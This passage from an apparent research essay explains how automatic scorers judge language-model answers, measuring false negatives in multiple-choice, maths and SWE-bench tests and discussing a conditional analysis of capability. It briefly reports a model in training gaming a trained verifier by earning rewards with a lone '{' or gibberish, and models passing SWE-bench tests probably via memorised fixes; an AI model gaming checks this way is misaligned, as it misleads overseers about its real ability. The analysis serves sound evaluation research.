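But the strict reading would also exclude much of the training on human feedback that Williams counts as selecting for content. In this training, a second network produces the ratings that change the model, and if it rates a false answer highly, training reinforces that answer. Williams still counts this as selecting for content because the people who trained the second network were judging what the responses meant. By the same reasoning, training against the answer key also selects for content, because somebody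 had to work out that 23 and 34 make 57 before "57" went into the key.

If we look that far back for causes, pretraining may qualify too, since many people wrote that Warsaw was the capital of Poland because it was. We could keep the distinction by asking what the developers would do about a mistake. If they found "56" in the answer key, they would correct it, because they want the reward to follow the real sums. A popular misconception in the pretraining text is not a mistake in the same sense, because a model meant to predict what people write should predict their misconceptions too.

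This test goes beyond Williams's rule because it depends on what developers intend a reward to do, as well as on what training has reinforced. If the test is right, a model trained with an answer key for sums can have addition as its task even if the key contains a few mistakes. A model that had learned to say "56" from a faulty key would then have failed at addition, although it earned the reward every time.

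## How automatic scoring turns tokens into a verdict

An answer key can be used to train or test a model, and either way a program has to compare the model's output with the key. Evaluators use several kinds of scorer for this, and each relies on an interpretation that somebody else has supplied.

| Scorer | What goes in | Rule | What comes out | Interpretation taken for granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
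| Letter probabilities | Question, listed options, key | Take the likeliest letter | Right or wrong, or a probability | A letter stands for the option beside it |
| Answer likelihoods | Question, candidate answers, key | Take the likeliest candidate | Right or wrong, or a probability | One wording can represent a whole meaning class |
| Exact match | Generated text, accepted answers | Extract the answer and compare characters | Right or wrong | The list covers every acceptable wording |
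| Symbolic equality | Generated and reference expressions | Parse both and check that they are equal | Right or wrong | Both follow the same notation |
| Code tests | Generated program, test cases | Run the program | Pass or fail | The tests capture what the task asked for |
| Model grader | Question, reference, generated answer | Ask another model whether the answer is correct | Yes or no | The grader reads the texts as a competent person would |

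### Comparing letters

Suppose a test asks "What is 23 + 34?" and lists four options: A is 47, B is 56, C is 57 and D is 67. The prompt x contains the question and the options, and ends with "Answer:". The scorer runs the token function once and compares the probabilities of four tokens:

ŷ = the letter L in {A, B, C, D} with the highest P(L | x)

If the model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60 and 0.20, with 0.05 left for all other tokens, the scorer takes C as the answer, ŷ. The model gets the mark if ŷ is the letter in the key.

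The same probabilities can produce other scores. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) compares accuracy (1 for this question) with the probability of the correct option (0.60) and with that option's share of the total probability on all the options (0.60/0.95, or 0.63). Accuracy changes only when the correct option overtakes the others, so a model can improve steadily during training without its accuracy rising.

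The scorer needs only the four probabilities and the key, not the question or the options. Its verdict is about addition only because the person who wrote the test worked out that 23 and 34 make 57, printed "57" beside the C, and put C in the key. The prompt connects the letter to the string "57", and people connect that string to a number.

Keeping to the listed options is also a different skill from choosing the right one. In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) gave models the answer options from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, without the questions. The models still put an average of 67% of their probability on the listed options, but their accuracy was only about 30%, compared with 25% for guessing. Adding the question raised the probability on the options by about 3 percentage points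 and accuracy by about 12.

### Comparing whole answers

An evaluator can also leave the options out of the prompt and score each candidate answer as a continuation of the question q. A candidate a with ℓ tokens, a₁ to a_ℓ, gets the score

log P(a | q) = Σ log P(a_j | q, a₁, …, a_{j−1}), for j from 1 to ℓ

The scorer treats the candidate with the highest score as the model's answer. Every extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than 1, so long candidates tend to lose. Evaluators often correct for this by dividing by the length:

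score(a) = (1/ℓ) log P(a | q)

Some evaluations measure length in characters instead of tokens. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes both as standard practice and notes that two phrasings of the same answer can still get different scores, because the likelihood is computed for specific tokens.

Like letter scoring, this method relies on the people who wrote the candidate answers and chose the correct one to supply the meaning. The test's author also picked one wording for each answer, and the method assumes that the probability of that wording measures how strongly the model favours the answer.

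### The likeliest string and the likeliest answer

To see how that assumption can fail, suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete replies to "What is 23 + 34?":

| Reply | Probability | Number it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| "67" | 0.35 | 67 |
| "57" | 0.30 | 57 |
| "fifty-seven" | 0.15 | 57 |
| "The answer is 57" | 0.10 | 57 |
| Other strings | 0.10 | Various |

The likeliest string is "67", which is wrong. But the model is more likely to give the right answer than that one, because three of the other replies mean the same thing. The probability of an answer m is the sum over its meaning class:

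P(m | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all strings s with I(s) = m

This extends the earlier formula for the probability of success to wrong answers. For 57 the sum is at least 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.55. For 67 it is between 0.35 and 0.45, reaching 0.45 only if all the other strings are ways of writing 67. So the most likely answer is right, but a scorer can find this out only by using an interpretation to decide which probabilities to add.

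Dividing by length doesn't solve the problem. Suppose "57" and "67" are one token each and "The answer is 57" is five. The average log-probabilities are then −1.20 for "57", −1.05 for "67" and −0.46 for the full sentence, so the full sentence scores highest and the model is marked correct. But "The answer is 67" would score −0.92 with a probability of only 0.01, higher than "57" alone with a probability of 0.30.

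Holtzman, West and colleagues named this effect in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) and studied it in GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" would be a good answer, but it isn't an option, and the probability a model gives it can't go to "Whirlpool bath". The puddle can then get the highest score because people write "puddle" more often than "whirlpool bath".

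They proposed dividing each candidate's probability by its probability after a generic prompt:

score(a) = P(a | q) / P(a | generic prompt)

For the bath question, the generic prompt was "? the answer is:". "Whirlpool bath" is an unlikely phrase after almost anything, so the ratio measures how much the question raises its probability. Across eight model sizes, the ratio gave the best or joint best accuracy on between 62.5% and 87% of the datasets. When Holtzman and colleagues tested the largest GPT-3 model on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, it scored 33.2% with raw probability, 43.8% with length normalisation and 58.0% with the ratio. But on HellaSwag, which asks for a sensible continuation of a passage, the same model scored 77.2% with length normalisation and only 53.5% with the ratio.

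However, the ratio does not add up the probabilities of different wordings with the same meaning. If "57" and "67" are equally likely after the generic prompt, dividing both by the same number leaves "67" ahead. The ratio corrects for how rare a wording is, which is only a rough guide to how much probability its synonyms have taken. Wiegreffe and colleagues add that it introduces a new kind of competition, because an option that answers many different questions gets a lower score.

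Holtzman and colleagues tested their explanation by reversing questions. One question in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, is whether "The bar closed because" should continue with "it was crowded" or "it was 3 AM". In the reversed version, the model scores "the bar closed" after each of the two reasons. The scored string is the same both times, so different wordings can't compete. GPT-3 gave the higher score to "it was crowded" in the original, but in the reversed version the score was higher with "it was 3 AM", the right answer. Changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability in the original from about −16 to about −20, but made almost no difference in the reversed version.

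The results for the whole dataset are less clear than this example. With raw probability, reversing the questions raised accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three. The largest model's accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.6%, while using the ratio on the original questions gave 89.2%. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original phrasing is more natural, which may have held the reversed scores down. Even so, the experiment doesn't show that removing competition accounts for the whole benefit of the ratio.

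Ordinary language models predict only forwards, and most questions are hard to reverse by hand. *What Makes the Preferred Thinking Direction for LLMs in Multiple-choice Questions?* (2025) applies the idea using models that predict text from right to left, which can score a question given its answer. It illustrates the problem with the question "Who barks?", where "dog" and "puppy" each have a probability of 0.3, so "cat" scores highest at 0.4.

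### How much competition is there?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a correction worked by reducing competition or in some other way. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore looked for a direct measure. Nobody can list every synonym of an option, but the synonyms can't hold more probability than the listed options leave over. If this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two options, competition can't have changed the model's choice:

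1 − Σ P(a_i | x) < P(top option | x) − P(second option | x)

In their example, "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. The remaining 0.10 is less than the gap of 0.20, so "whirlpool bath" wins even if every other string is a synonym for "puddle". Competition does change the choice in the addition example, where "57" and "67" are the only options and the remaining 0.35 exceeds the gap of 0.05.

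They applied this test to six models on three datasets. When they listed the options with letters and included one worked example, every model put nearly all its probability on the letters. Each answer then has a single short name, so little probability is left for synonyms. For models further trained to follow instructions, when the prompt listed the options and gave two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the questions.

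Removing competition did not always improve accuracy. Two of the models without that further training, GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, did best when the prompt contained no options, even though they then put the least probability on the listed answers. Holtzman and colleagues' ratio always helped when the prompt left the options out, but it generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models. So the best way to score a model depended on its training.

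These models are old, but the choice of format still matters for *base models*, which have had only pretraining. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* compares scoring letters with scoring full answers, and includes a mixed format that lists the options but scores their text.

### Scoring the text a model writes

If the model writes a reply, the scorer has to find the answer in it before deciding whether the answer is right. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give a confidence level with each answer and marked the answers with four kinds of scorer.

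| Scorer | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Exact match | Two versions of HotPotQA (questions that combine facts from several paragraphs) |
| Symbolic equality | GSM8K, MATH-500 and Big-Math (mathematics) |
| Code tests | MBPP (short Python programs) |
| Model grader | TriviaQA and SimpleQA (general facts), CommonsenseQA, GPQA (science) and MedQA (medicine) |

They prompt the model to put its final answer between two tags, and a program copies the text between them. If the tags are missing, the program adds "Thinking time ended. My final answer is" to the reply and has the model continue. This extraction already treats only one part of the text as the answer. A reply may contain both 67, a rejected candidate, and 57, the final answer, but only 57 should count.

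**Exact match** then compares the extracted string with a reference answer or a list of accepted answers. In the addition example, comparing the whole reply with "57" gives the model a 30% chance of a mark. Extracting the numeral from "The answer is 57" raises this to 40%, and accepting "fifty-seven" as well raises it to 55%. The model's probabilities are the same in all three cases. Evaluators have to measure how often real tests lose marks this way.

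**Symbolic equality** accepts more of the answers with the right meaning, without needing a longer list. A program parses the answer and the reference as mathematics and checks whether they are equal, so "1/2" can match "0.5". Luo and colleagues used math-verify for this, and kept only the Big-Math problems with numerical answers so that checking would be reliable. Such a program has to assume a notation. For example, "1,5" is one and a half in German, but in English it may be a list of two numbers. An equality check can also accept too much, since it would pass the earlier program that only repeats the sum.

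Code tests depend on the definition of the programming language and the choice of test cases. In MBPP, a program must pass every test supplied with the problem.

**A model grader** can accept wordings that nobody listed or wrote a rule for. Luo and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and asked it to reply "YES" or "NO". They left out the model's reasoning in case it biased the grader. A program still has to look for "YES" in the grader's output, so the last step is a string comparison. Any judgement about meaning has to come from the grader's token function.

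The choice of grader affected their results. They measured the error rate among the most confident answers, and averaged it as they included more and more of the less confident ones, so a lower figure is better. They marked one set of answers three times:

| Grader | Luo and colleagues' method | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.59 | 0.60 |

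Their method ranked first with all three graders, which supports their claim that it is better. But its lead shrank from 0.04 to 0.01, and its score rose by more than a quarter even though the answers hadn't changed. These results don't show whether any of the graders was right.

An average over several datasets can also combine the results of different scorers. Luo and colleagues report an average of 0.41 over six datasets that differ from the training data. A program that checks symbolic equality marked two of them, and Llama-3.1-8B marked the other four. Luo and colleagues also describe the scoring of MedQA inconsistently. They list it among the datasets marked by the model, but elsewhere say they matched the letter of the answer, with extra patterns to catch replies such as "D. Nitrofurantoin". A reply that names the right drug in unexpected words might pass with the model and fail with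 the patterns.

### Grouping answers without a key

Meaning classes are also useful when there is no reference answer. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) wanted to predict when a model would make something up. They focused on wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning the model may give a different one if asked again. A model can vary its wording without making anything up, so they needed to measure variation in meaning.

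They had a model answer each question ten times, then sorted the answers by *mutual entailment*. One sentence entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and two answers go into the same class if each entails the other. Another language model, GPT-3.5, judged entailment and was shown the question, because "Paris" on its own doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris", but it does as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" To save time, the procedure compares a new answer with only one member of each existing class. This assumes that if one answer entails a second, and the second entails a third, then the first entails the third. That is true of entailment, but a model's judgements of entailment may not follow the same rule.

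The next step is to add up the probabilities in each class c and calculate the entropy, a measure of how widely they are spread:

SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), over all classes c

In the addition example, if we count the other strings as one class, the classes have probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, and the *semantic entropy* is 0.93. If we treat every reply in the table as a separate answer, the entropy is 1.47. If every reply meant 57 but the wording varied, the semantic entropy would be zero. When token probabilities aren't available, we can use the share of the ten answers in each class instead.

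Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. They calculated the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It was 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.69 for entropy over strings (chance is 0.5). Grouping answers by meaning therefore helped distinguish correct answers from errors better than string probabilities alone.

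Mutual entailment can group answers incorrectly. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but the year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put the answers in different classes and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say the difference probably didn't matter for this question but would for others. Which answers belong together depends partly on how much precision the question requires.

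Computing semantic entropy requires interpreting a model's answers but doesn't require any facts about the world. If Poland moved its capital, a model that always answered "Warsaw" would be wrong but would still have an entropy of zero. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method doesn't detect consistent errors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) makes the same limitation explicit by treating semantic entropy as a function of only the model's output distribution.

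Later researchers have kept the formula but changed how they form the classes. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detection methods, keeps mutual entailment but uses a different model to judge it. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) drops entailment and instead uses a multilingual program to turn each answer into a vector, then groups answers whose vectors have a similarity above 0.75. That rule could group "The capital is Warsaw" with "The capital is Kraków" if their vectors were close enough, although neither entails the other.

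*Reliability Scales Inversely* takes a single claim and sorts 25 answers by whether they entail it, contradict it or do neither. With only three classes, the entropy can't exceed ln 3, or about 1.10. Ten answers that each form their own class would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. The same entropy can therefore indicate great uncertainty in one study and moderate uncertainty in another.

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compared automatic groupings with those of a human rater. Methods based on entailment and on vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.89 on three measures of agreement, where 1 is perfect. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) raises another objection, that semantic entropy is unreliable on its own because small changes to a model can greatly alter the probabilities of its answers.

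*Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate semantic entropy from a model's internal activity. The probe learns from entropy values that depend partly on another model's judgements of whether one answer entails another, though the probe doesn't compare answers itself. If that other model treats "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers, the probe learns to treat the difference as uncertainty.

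## Correct answers that are scored as failures

A *false negative* is a correct answer that a scorer rejects, such as "fifty-seven" when an exact-match test expects "57". Several groups have measured how often this happens in multiple-choice tests, mathematics and programming, and their figures range from about 5% to well over half. Some figures are shares of all correct answers and others are shares of the answers or problems marked wrong, so they can't all be compared directly.

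### The likeliest letter and the written reply

Scoring by letter probabilities assumes that the most likely letter is the answer the model would give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested this in *My Answer is C* with six models trained to follow instructions. For each question, they recorded the most likely option letter at the start of the reply, then let the model write the whole reply and used a separate classifier to identify the option it chose. The table shows their results on MMLU when the prompt included the instruction to "only give a single letter".

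| Model | Questions where letter and reply disagree | Accuracy of the reply | Accuracy of the likeliest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

The choice of scorer lowered the smallest Llama model's score by six points and the Mistral and Mixtral models' scores by less than one. These losses are much smaller than the rate at which the letter and the reply disagree, because both can be wrong when they disagree, and sometimes only the letter is right.

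The researchers used greedy sampling, so each reply began with the most likely token. If that token was an option letter, it was also the most likely of the option letters, and the two methods would nearly always agree. A disagreement therefore usually means that the reply began with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal. In those cases the scorer compared letter probabilities at a point where the model did not write a letter.

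The probabilities a model assigns to answer letters can depend heavily on the prompt. In a test using opinion-survey questions, Wang and colleagues added an example of the format that ended in "Answer: C". Llama 2 70B then gave C the highest probability about 85% of the time, although its written replies were spread more evenly over the options.

Written replies are harder to score. In a hand-labelled sample of the survey replies, simple string matching identified the chosen option only 55% of the time. A language model the researchers trained on about 1,000 labelled replies got 99% right.

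Scoring a model's written reply instead of its most probable answer letter can also lower its score. When Wang and colleagues scored replies, Llama 2 7B failed the whole MMLU subject "moral scenarios" because it refused every question, though it still assigned the highest probability to one answer letter each time. On Harding and Sharadin's definition, only a failed attempt counts against a capability, and a refusal is arguably not an attempt. The refusals are therefore poor evidence of whether the model could have answered such questions, though they are good evidence that users won't get answers.

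*Look at the Text* (2024) also reports that written answers changed less than first-token answers when researchers altered the questions, except in a model whose two kinds of answer mostly agreed. All these models are several generations old, so the rates in the table may not apply to current ones. But the two kinds of answer could still disagree in any model that starts its reply with something other than an answer letter, as models that write out their reasoning first always do.

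### Learning to answer by letter

Base models have a different difficulty with letters, since nobody has trained them to answer questions. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, scored 15 base models in the letter format and in a *cloze* format, which compares whole answers without listing the options.

They also followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. Until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, its letter score on MMLU was no better than guessing, but its cloze score was already above chance. The model must have had some information that favoured the right answers before it could pick out their letters. Knowledge of the subject is the natural explanation, though words that tend to occur together can also raise a cloze score. Later in training, the letter score overtook the cloze score.

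The cloze format scores strong models too low. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze. Cloze scoring is distorted by the competition between wordings described earlier, and it can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above", which only makes sense beside the other options.

The choice of format can therefore change how two models compare. On one public leaderboard, which used the cloze format for ARC-Challenge, Llama 2 13B scored 59.4% and Llama 3 8B scored 60.2%. Meta, which had the models answer by letter, reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both gave the models 25 worked examples, so a reader could easily have thought the two sets of scores came from the same test.

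Gu and colleagues recommend running both formats and reporting the better score. Like choosing the best of several relabellings, this can raise a score by luck, but the effect is small. A model that guessed independently in both formats on ARC-Challenge's 1,172 questions would gain about 0.7 percentage points on average. The better format also depends on the task. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which both ask for the best way to complete a text, the reported score came from the cloze format for all 15 models, including Llama 3 70B.

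*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later family of models, also uses the better of the two scores.

### Programs that mark mathematics

Two measures describe how well a program marks mathematical answers:

precision = correct answers accepted / all answers accepted

recall = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

If the program accepts almost no wrong answers, the score it reports is roughly the model's true accuracy multiplied by the recall.

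*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured both for three widely used programs. The VERL verifier mainly matches strings. The Qwen-Math verifier and math-verify, the program that Luo and colleagues used, also parse mathematical notation. The researchers had several models answer 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics collections, and used GPT-4o to label which answers matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of GPT-4o's labels, including some from a fifth collection that covers subjects such as physics and finance, and largely agreed with them. The table gives the recall on answers from one strong model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

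| Program | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| math-verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was at least 0.98 in every case, so an accepted answer was almost certainly right, but rejection was much weaker evidence that an answer was wrong. A model that answered every WebInstruct-Verified problem correctly, in this model's style, would score only 47% with math-verify.

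Huang and colleagues report an average recall of 86% for mathematics, which means that the programs reject 14% of correct answers. The 86% figure matches the average for VERL alone. The two programs that parse notation average 92% and 93%, so they reject about half as many correct answers.

They also found that math-verify's recall was lower for stronger models, averaging 0.92 for two models that write long chains of thought. They think this is because only strong models solve the harder problems, whose answers are more complicated to check. The lower recall can make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a weaker model gets 60% of a test right with a recall of 0.98, and a stronger one gets 80% right with a recall of 0.92. Their reported scores are about 59% and 74%, so the 20-point gap between them is measured as 15.

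### Which answers the programs miss

For *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, another common marking program, rejected about 226,000 of the answers. Two language models re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

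The figure is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's summary presents it as a share of all responses. There were four responses to each problem and at least a million in total, so the 87,000 make up less than 9% of all responses. This is much closer to what Huang and colleagues found for mathematics.

The most common cause was ordinary language in either the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. These are examples of each cause that Xu and colleagues list:

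| Difference | Reference answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Equivalent expressions | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Form of a number | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Order of a list | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbol | πk | nπ |

Some of these are more clearly correct than others. 1/∛4 is exactly 2^(−2/3), but 85.71 is only close to 600/7, and a teacher who asked for an exact answer would be right to reject it. The number of false negatives therefore depends on what the question asked for and how strictly someone reads it.

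A program often can't recognise that two answers match without the question. In an example from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer is π/4 and the model's answer is 45°. These are equal because the problem is about an angle, but a program can't determine that from the two strings alone, even with more rules for rewriting expressions.

Both groups therefore use a language model to recheck rejected answers. On Skywork-OR1, adding the best model that Huang and colleagues tried raised math-verify's recall from 0.88 to 0.98 and lowered its precision only from 0.99 to 0.98.

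### Rewards for the wrong form

When developers use the same programs to reward models in training, a false negative can also change what the model learns. In the method both groups used, the model writes several answers to each question and learns from the difference between those that earn a reward and those that don't. If the program rejects every answer, the model learns nothing from that question. Early in one training run by Xu and colleagues, Prime Verifier rejected every answer to about half of the questions, but according to the language models, only 35% of the questions had no correct answer.

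Xu and colleagues then trained a small model, TinyV, to do the second check. A Qwen model trained with both verifiers scored 68.7% on a new benchmark of hard-to-verify answers, compared with 58.6% for one trained with Prime Verifier alone. The difference was small on ordinary benchmarks, and the model trained with Prime Verifier alone did slightly better on one of them, AMC. Prime Verifier also marked the ordinary benchmarks, so those scores may understate the improvement.

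A model used to give a second opinion can also accept wrong answers. In the training runs by Huang and colleagues, using an unmodified DeepSeek model for second opinions raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 55.0% to 57.3%. They then used a version they had trained to judge answers, which had done better on their fixed set of examples. After about 450 steps, the model in training was earning rewards with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. Its best average accuracy was only 55.6%, and its performance later collapsed. This didn't happen with xVerify-3B, a verifier that gives a verdict without writing out its reasoning first.

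### Hidden tests for code

Tests in programming benchmarks can require one particular form of solution, although wording should matter less there because solutions are judged by what they do. SWE-bench takes problems from real software projects. The model receives the code and a description of a bug or missing feature, and has to change the code to fix the bug or add the feature. Hidden tests then check that the change works and hasn't broken anything else.

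OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reports that tests in the original SWE-bench were often too specific and sometimes unrelated to the problem, so they could reject correct solutions. Experts reviewed 1,699 problems in 2024 and kept 500, which became SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that many bad tests remained in the benchmark. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The problem counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

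| Finding | Share of audited problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require details that a correct solution doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% | 56 |

One problem from the first group concerns pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description. A solution that does the same work under another name fails before the tests check what it does.

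The second group includes a problem from the mathematics library SymPy. The original programmer fixed three faults in one function, and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described fault and then failed the tests. Such a solution is correct if the task is to do what the description asks, although it is less complete than the original.

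According to OpenAI's summary, all the faulty problems, 59.4% of those audited, reject correct solutions. The evidence is clearest for the first group, the 35.5% of audited problems whose tests demand unnecessary details. For the second group, it depends on how one defines the task. Neither 59.4% nor 35.5% is a rate for the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only problems that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems had no faults, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty, and 9.8% would have tests that demand unnecessary details.

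The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Faulty problems could account for much of the remaining 19.1%. But some models passed tests that were nearly impossible to pass fairly, probably because they had seen the original fixes in training, so subtracting the faulty problems from the unsolved ones would not give an accurate count of real failures.

OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later the same year. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the broken tasks can be too strict, too vague or misleading. Tasks that are too strict reject correct solutions, but vague ones may not define a correct solution at all, so the 30% is not a count of false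 negatives either.

*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes one person's audit of the whole set. The audit found that between 15% and 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. Some tests required the exact class names used in the original code. One auditor's judgement is weaker evidence than a review by several engineers, but it supports the same conclusion.

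OpenAI also warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent *safety cases*, which are arguments that a model is safe to use. An understated score is most dangerous in a safety case, because a developer may release a model on the grounds that it can't do something.

### When the format is part of the claim

A defender of strict scoring can reply that following a format is a capability, and often a valuable one. An accurate answer in the wrong format may be useless if another program has to read it. For example, many models put three backticks before and after a program so that a chat window will display it as code. A test that runs the whole reply as Python will then fail, even if the program is correct. That failure matters to a developer who plans to run replies without editing them, but it isn't evidence that the model can't write the program.

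This defence works only if the task specifies the required format and the scorer checks for it. In the pylint problem, nobody had told the model which function name to use. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the prompt specified a single letter, and Llama 2 7B seems to have ignored this in about half its replies. But the first-token score didn't penalise the model, because the scorer took a letter from its probabilities whether or not it would have written one. The 34.9% is therefore a poor measure of the model's knowledge, and it doesn't measure how well the model followed the format.

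Where the format is stated and checked, the score measures two things together. Suppose a prompt asks for answers in numerals, and a model replies to 100 sums as follows:

| | In numerals | In words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right number | 40 | 35 | 75 |
| Wrong number | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An exact-match scorer gives the model 40%, which is the right figure for the claim that it can add and give the answer in numerals. That figure is too low for the claim that the model can add, which it did in 75 of 100 replies, and for the claim that it can keep to numerals, which it did in 60. Scoring only the replies in numerals doesn't recover the 75% either. It gives 40 out of 60, or 67%, because the model in this example was more accurate when it used words.

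An evaluator who knows only the 40% score can say that the model added correctly at least 40 times. The low score is evidence that the model does not reliably both add and use numerals under this prompt, but it doesn't show which of the two went wrong. In a multiple-choice test, the evaluator can conclude even less, because guessing alone produces some right answers.

To support the claim that a model can't add, an evaluator has to rule out the format as the cause of its low score. The simplest way is to read the failed replies. Another is to ask the same questions in a second format, as Gu and colleagues did with base models, or to include a few worked examples in the prompt. If the score stays low, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the ability. Llama 2 7B got only 41.0% on MMLU even when Wang and colleagues scored its full replies, so the letter format accounts for little of its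 low score.

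## Matching answers that do not show the capability

Scorers also make the opposite mistake and accept answers that do not show the capability. In an example from Harding and Sharadin, a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies "57". An exact-match scorer would mark the reply correct, but the model may only have followed the first sentence, without adding the two numbers. In a variant, the user asks for a random number between 50 and 60, and the model happens to produce 57.

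A longer test would expose both replies. Of the 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, only 38 add up to 57, so a model that always answered "57" would score under 0.5%. Other shortcuts would still work on a long test. Kevin, the man with the Ming vases, might have seen every vase before and memorised which were forgeries. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, in a test where the worn ones all happen to be forgeries. Either way, he would get full marks without being able to detect a forgery.

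Harding and Sharadin cite the case of BERT, an early language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote to make those rules fail.

### Succeeding whenever it tries

Harding and Sharadin think that most people who test models work with a simple definition: a model is able to X if there are some background conditions under which it reliably succeeds at X. "Reliably" excludes a program that picks every token at random, which would sooner or later answer any question correctly. It doesn't exclude Kevin's memory. They therefore borrow from a philosophical tradition in which a person can do something if she would succeed if she tried. Their *conditional analysis* is as follows:

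A language model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at the task across queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task.

They call this "trying" for short, but they don't mean that the model has a will or an intention. Saying that an output is directed at adding explains it by a goal, and a good explanation of this kind predicts what the model would have done given a different input. An attempt can fail, so a model that answers "58" to 23 + 34 may still have been trying to add.

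The condition rules out two kinds of misleading evidence. Kevin's correct verdicts no longer support the claim that he can detect forgeries, because the best explanation is that he remembers the vases. Refusals no longer count as evidence that a model lacks a capability, because they are not attempts. Harding and Sharadin use this to explain why training on human feedback can make a model much less likely to produce hate speech without removing its ability to do so. The training mostly changes how often the model tries to produce it.

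### Changing the question and changing the wording

To find out whether an output is directed at X, Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test with two conditions:

- The output changes when the input changes in a way that is relevant to X.
- The output stays the same when the input changes in a way that is irrelevant to X.

A relevant change alters the query, while an irrelevant one alters only its wording. If we replace 23 with 24 in the first example, a model that is following the instruction to output 57 will still output "57", so it fails the first condition. The model that picks random numbers will probably fail the second, since its answer may change when we write "plus" instead of "+". We can test the rival explanations in the same way. If the first model is repeating the number in the instruction, changing that number should change the output, but changing "output" to "say"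 should not.

The table shows three changes to the plain question "What is 23 + 34?"

| New input | Numbers | Sum | What an adding model's answer should do |
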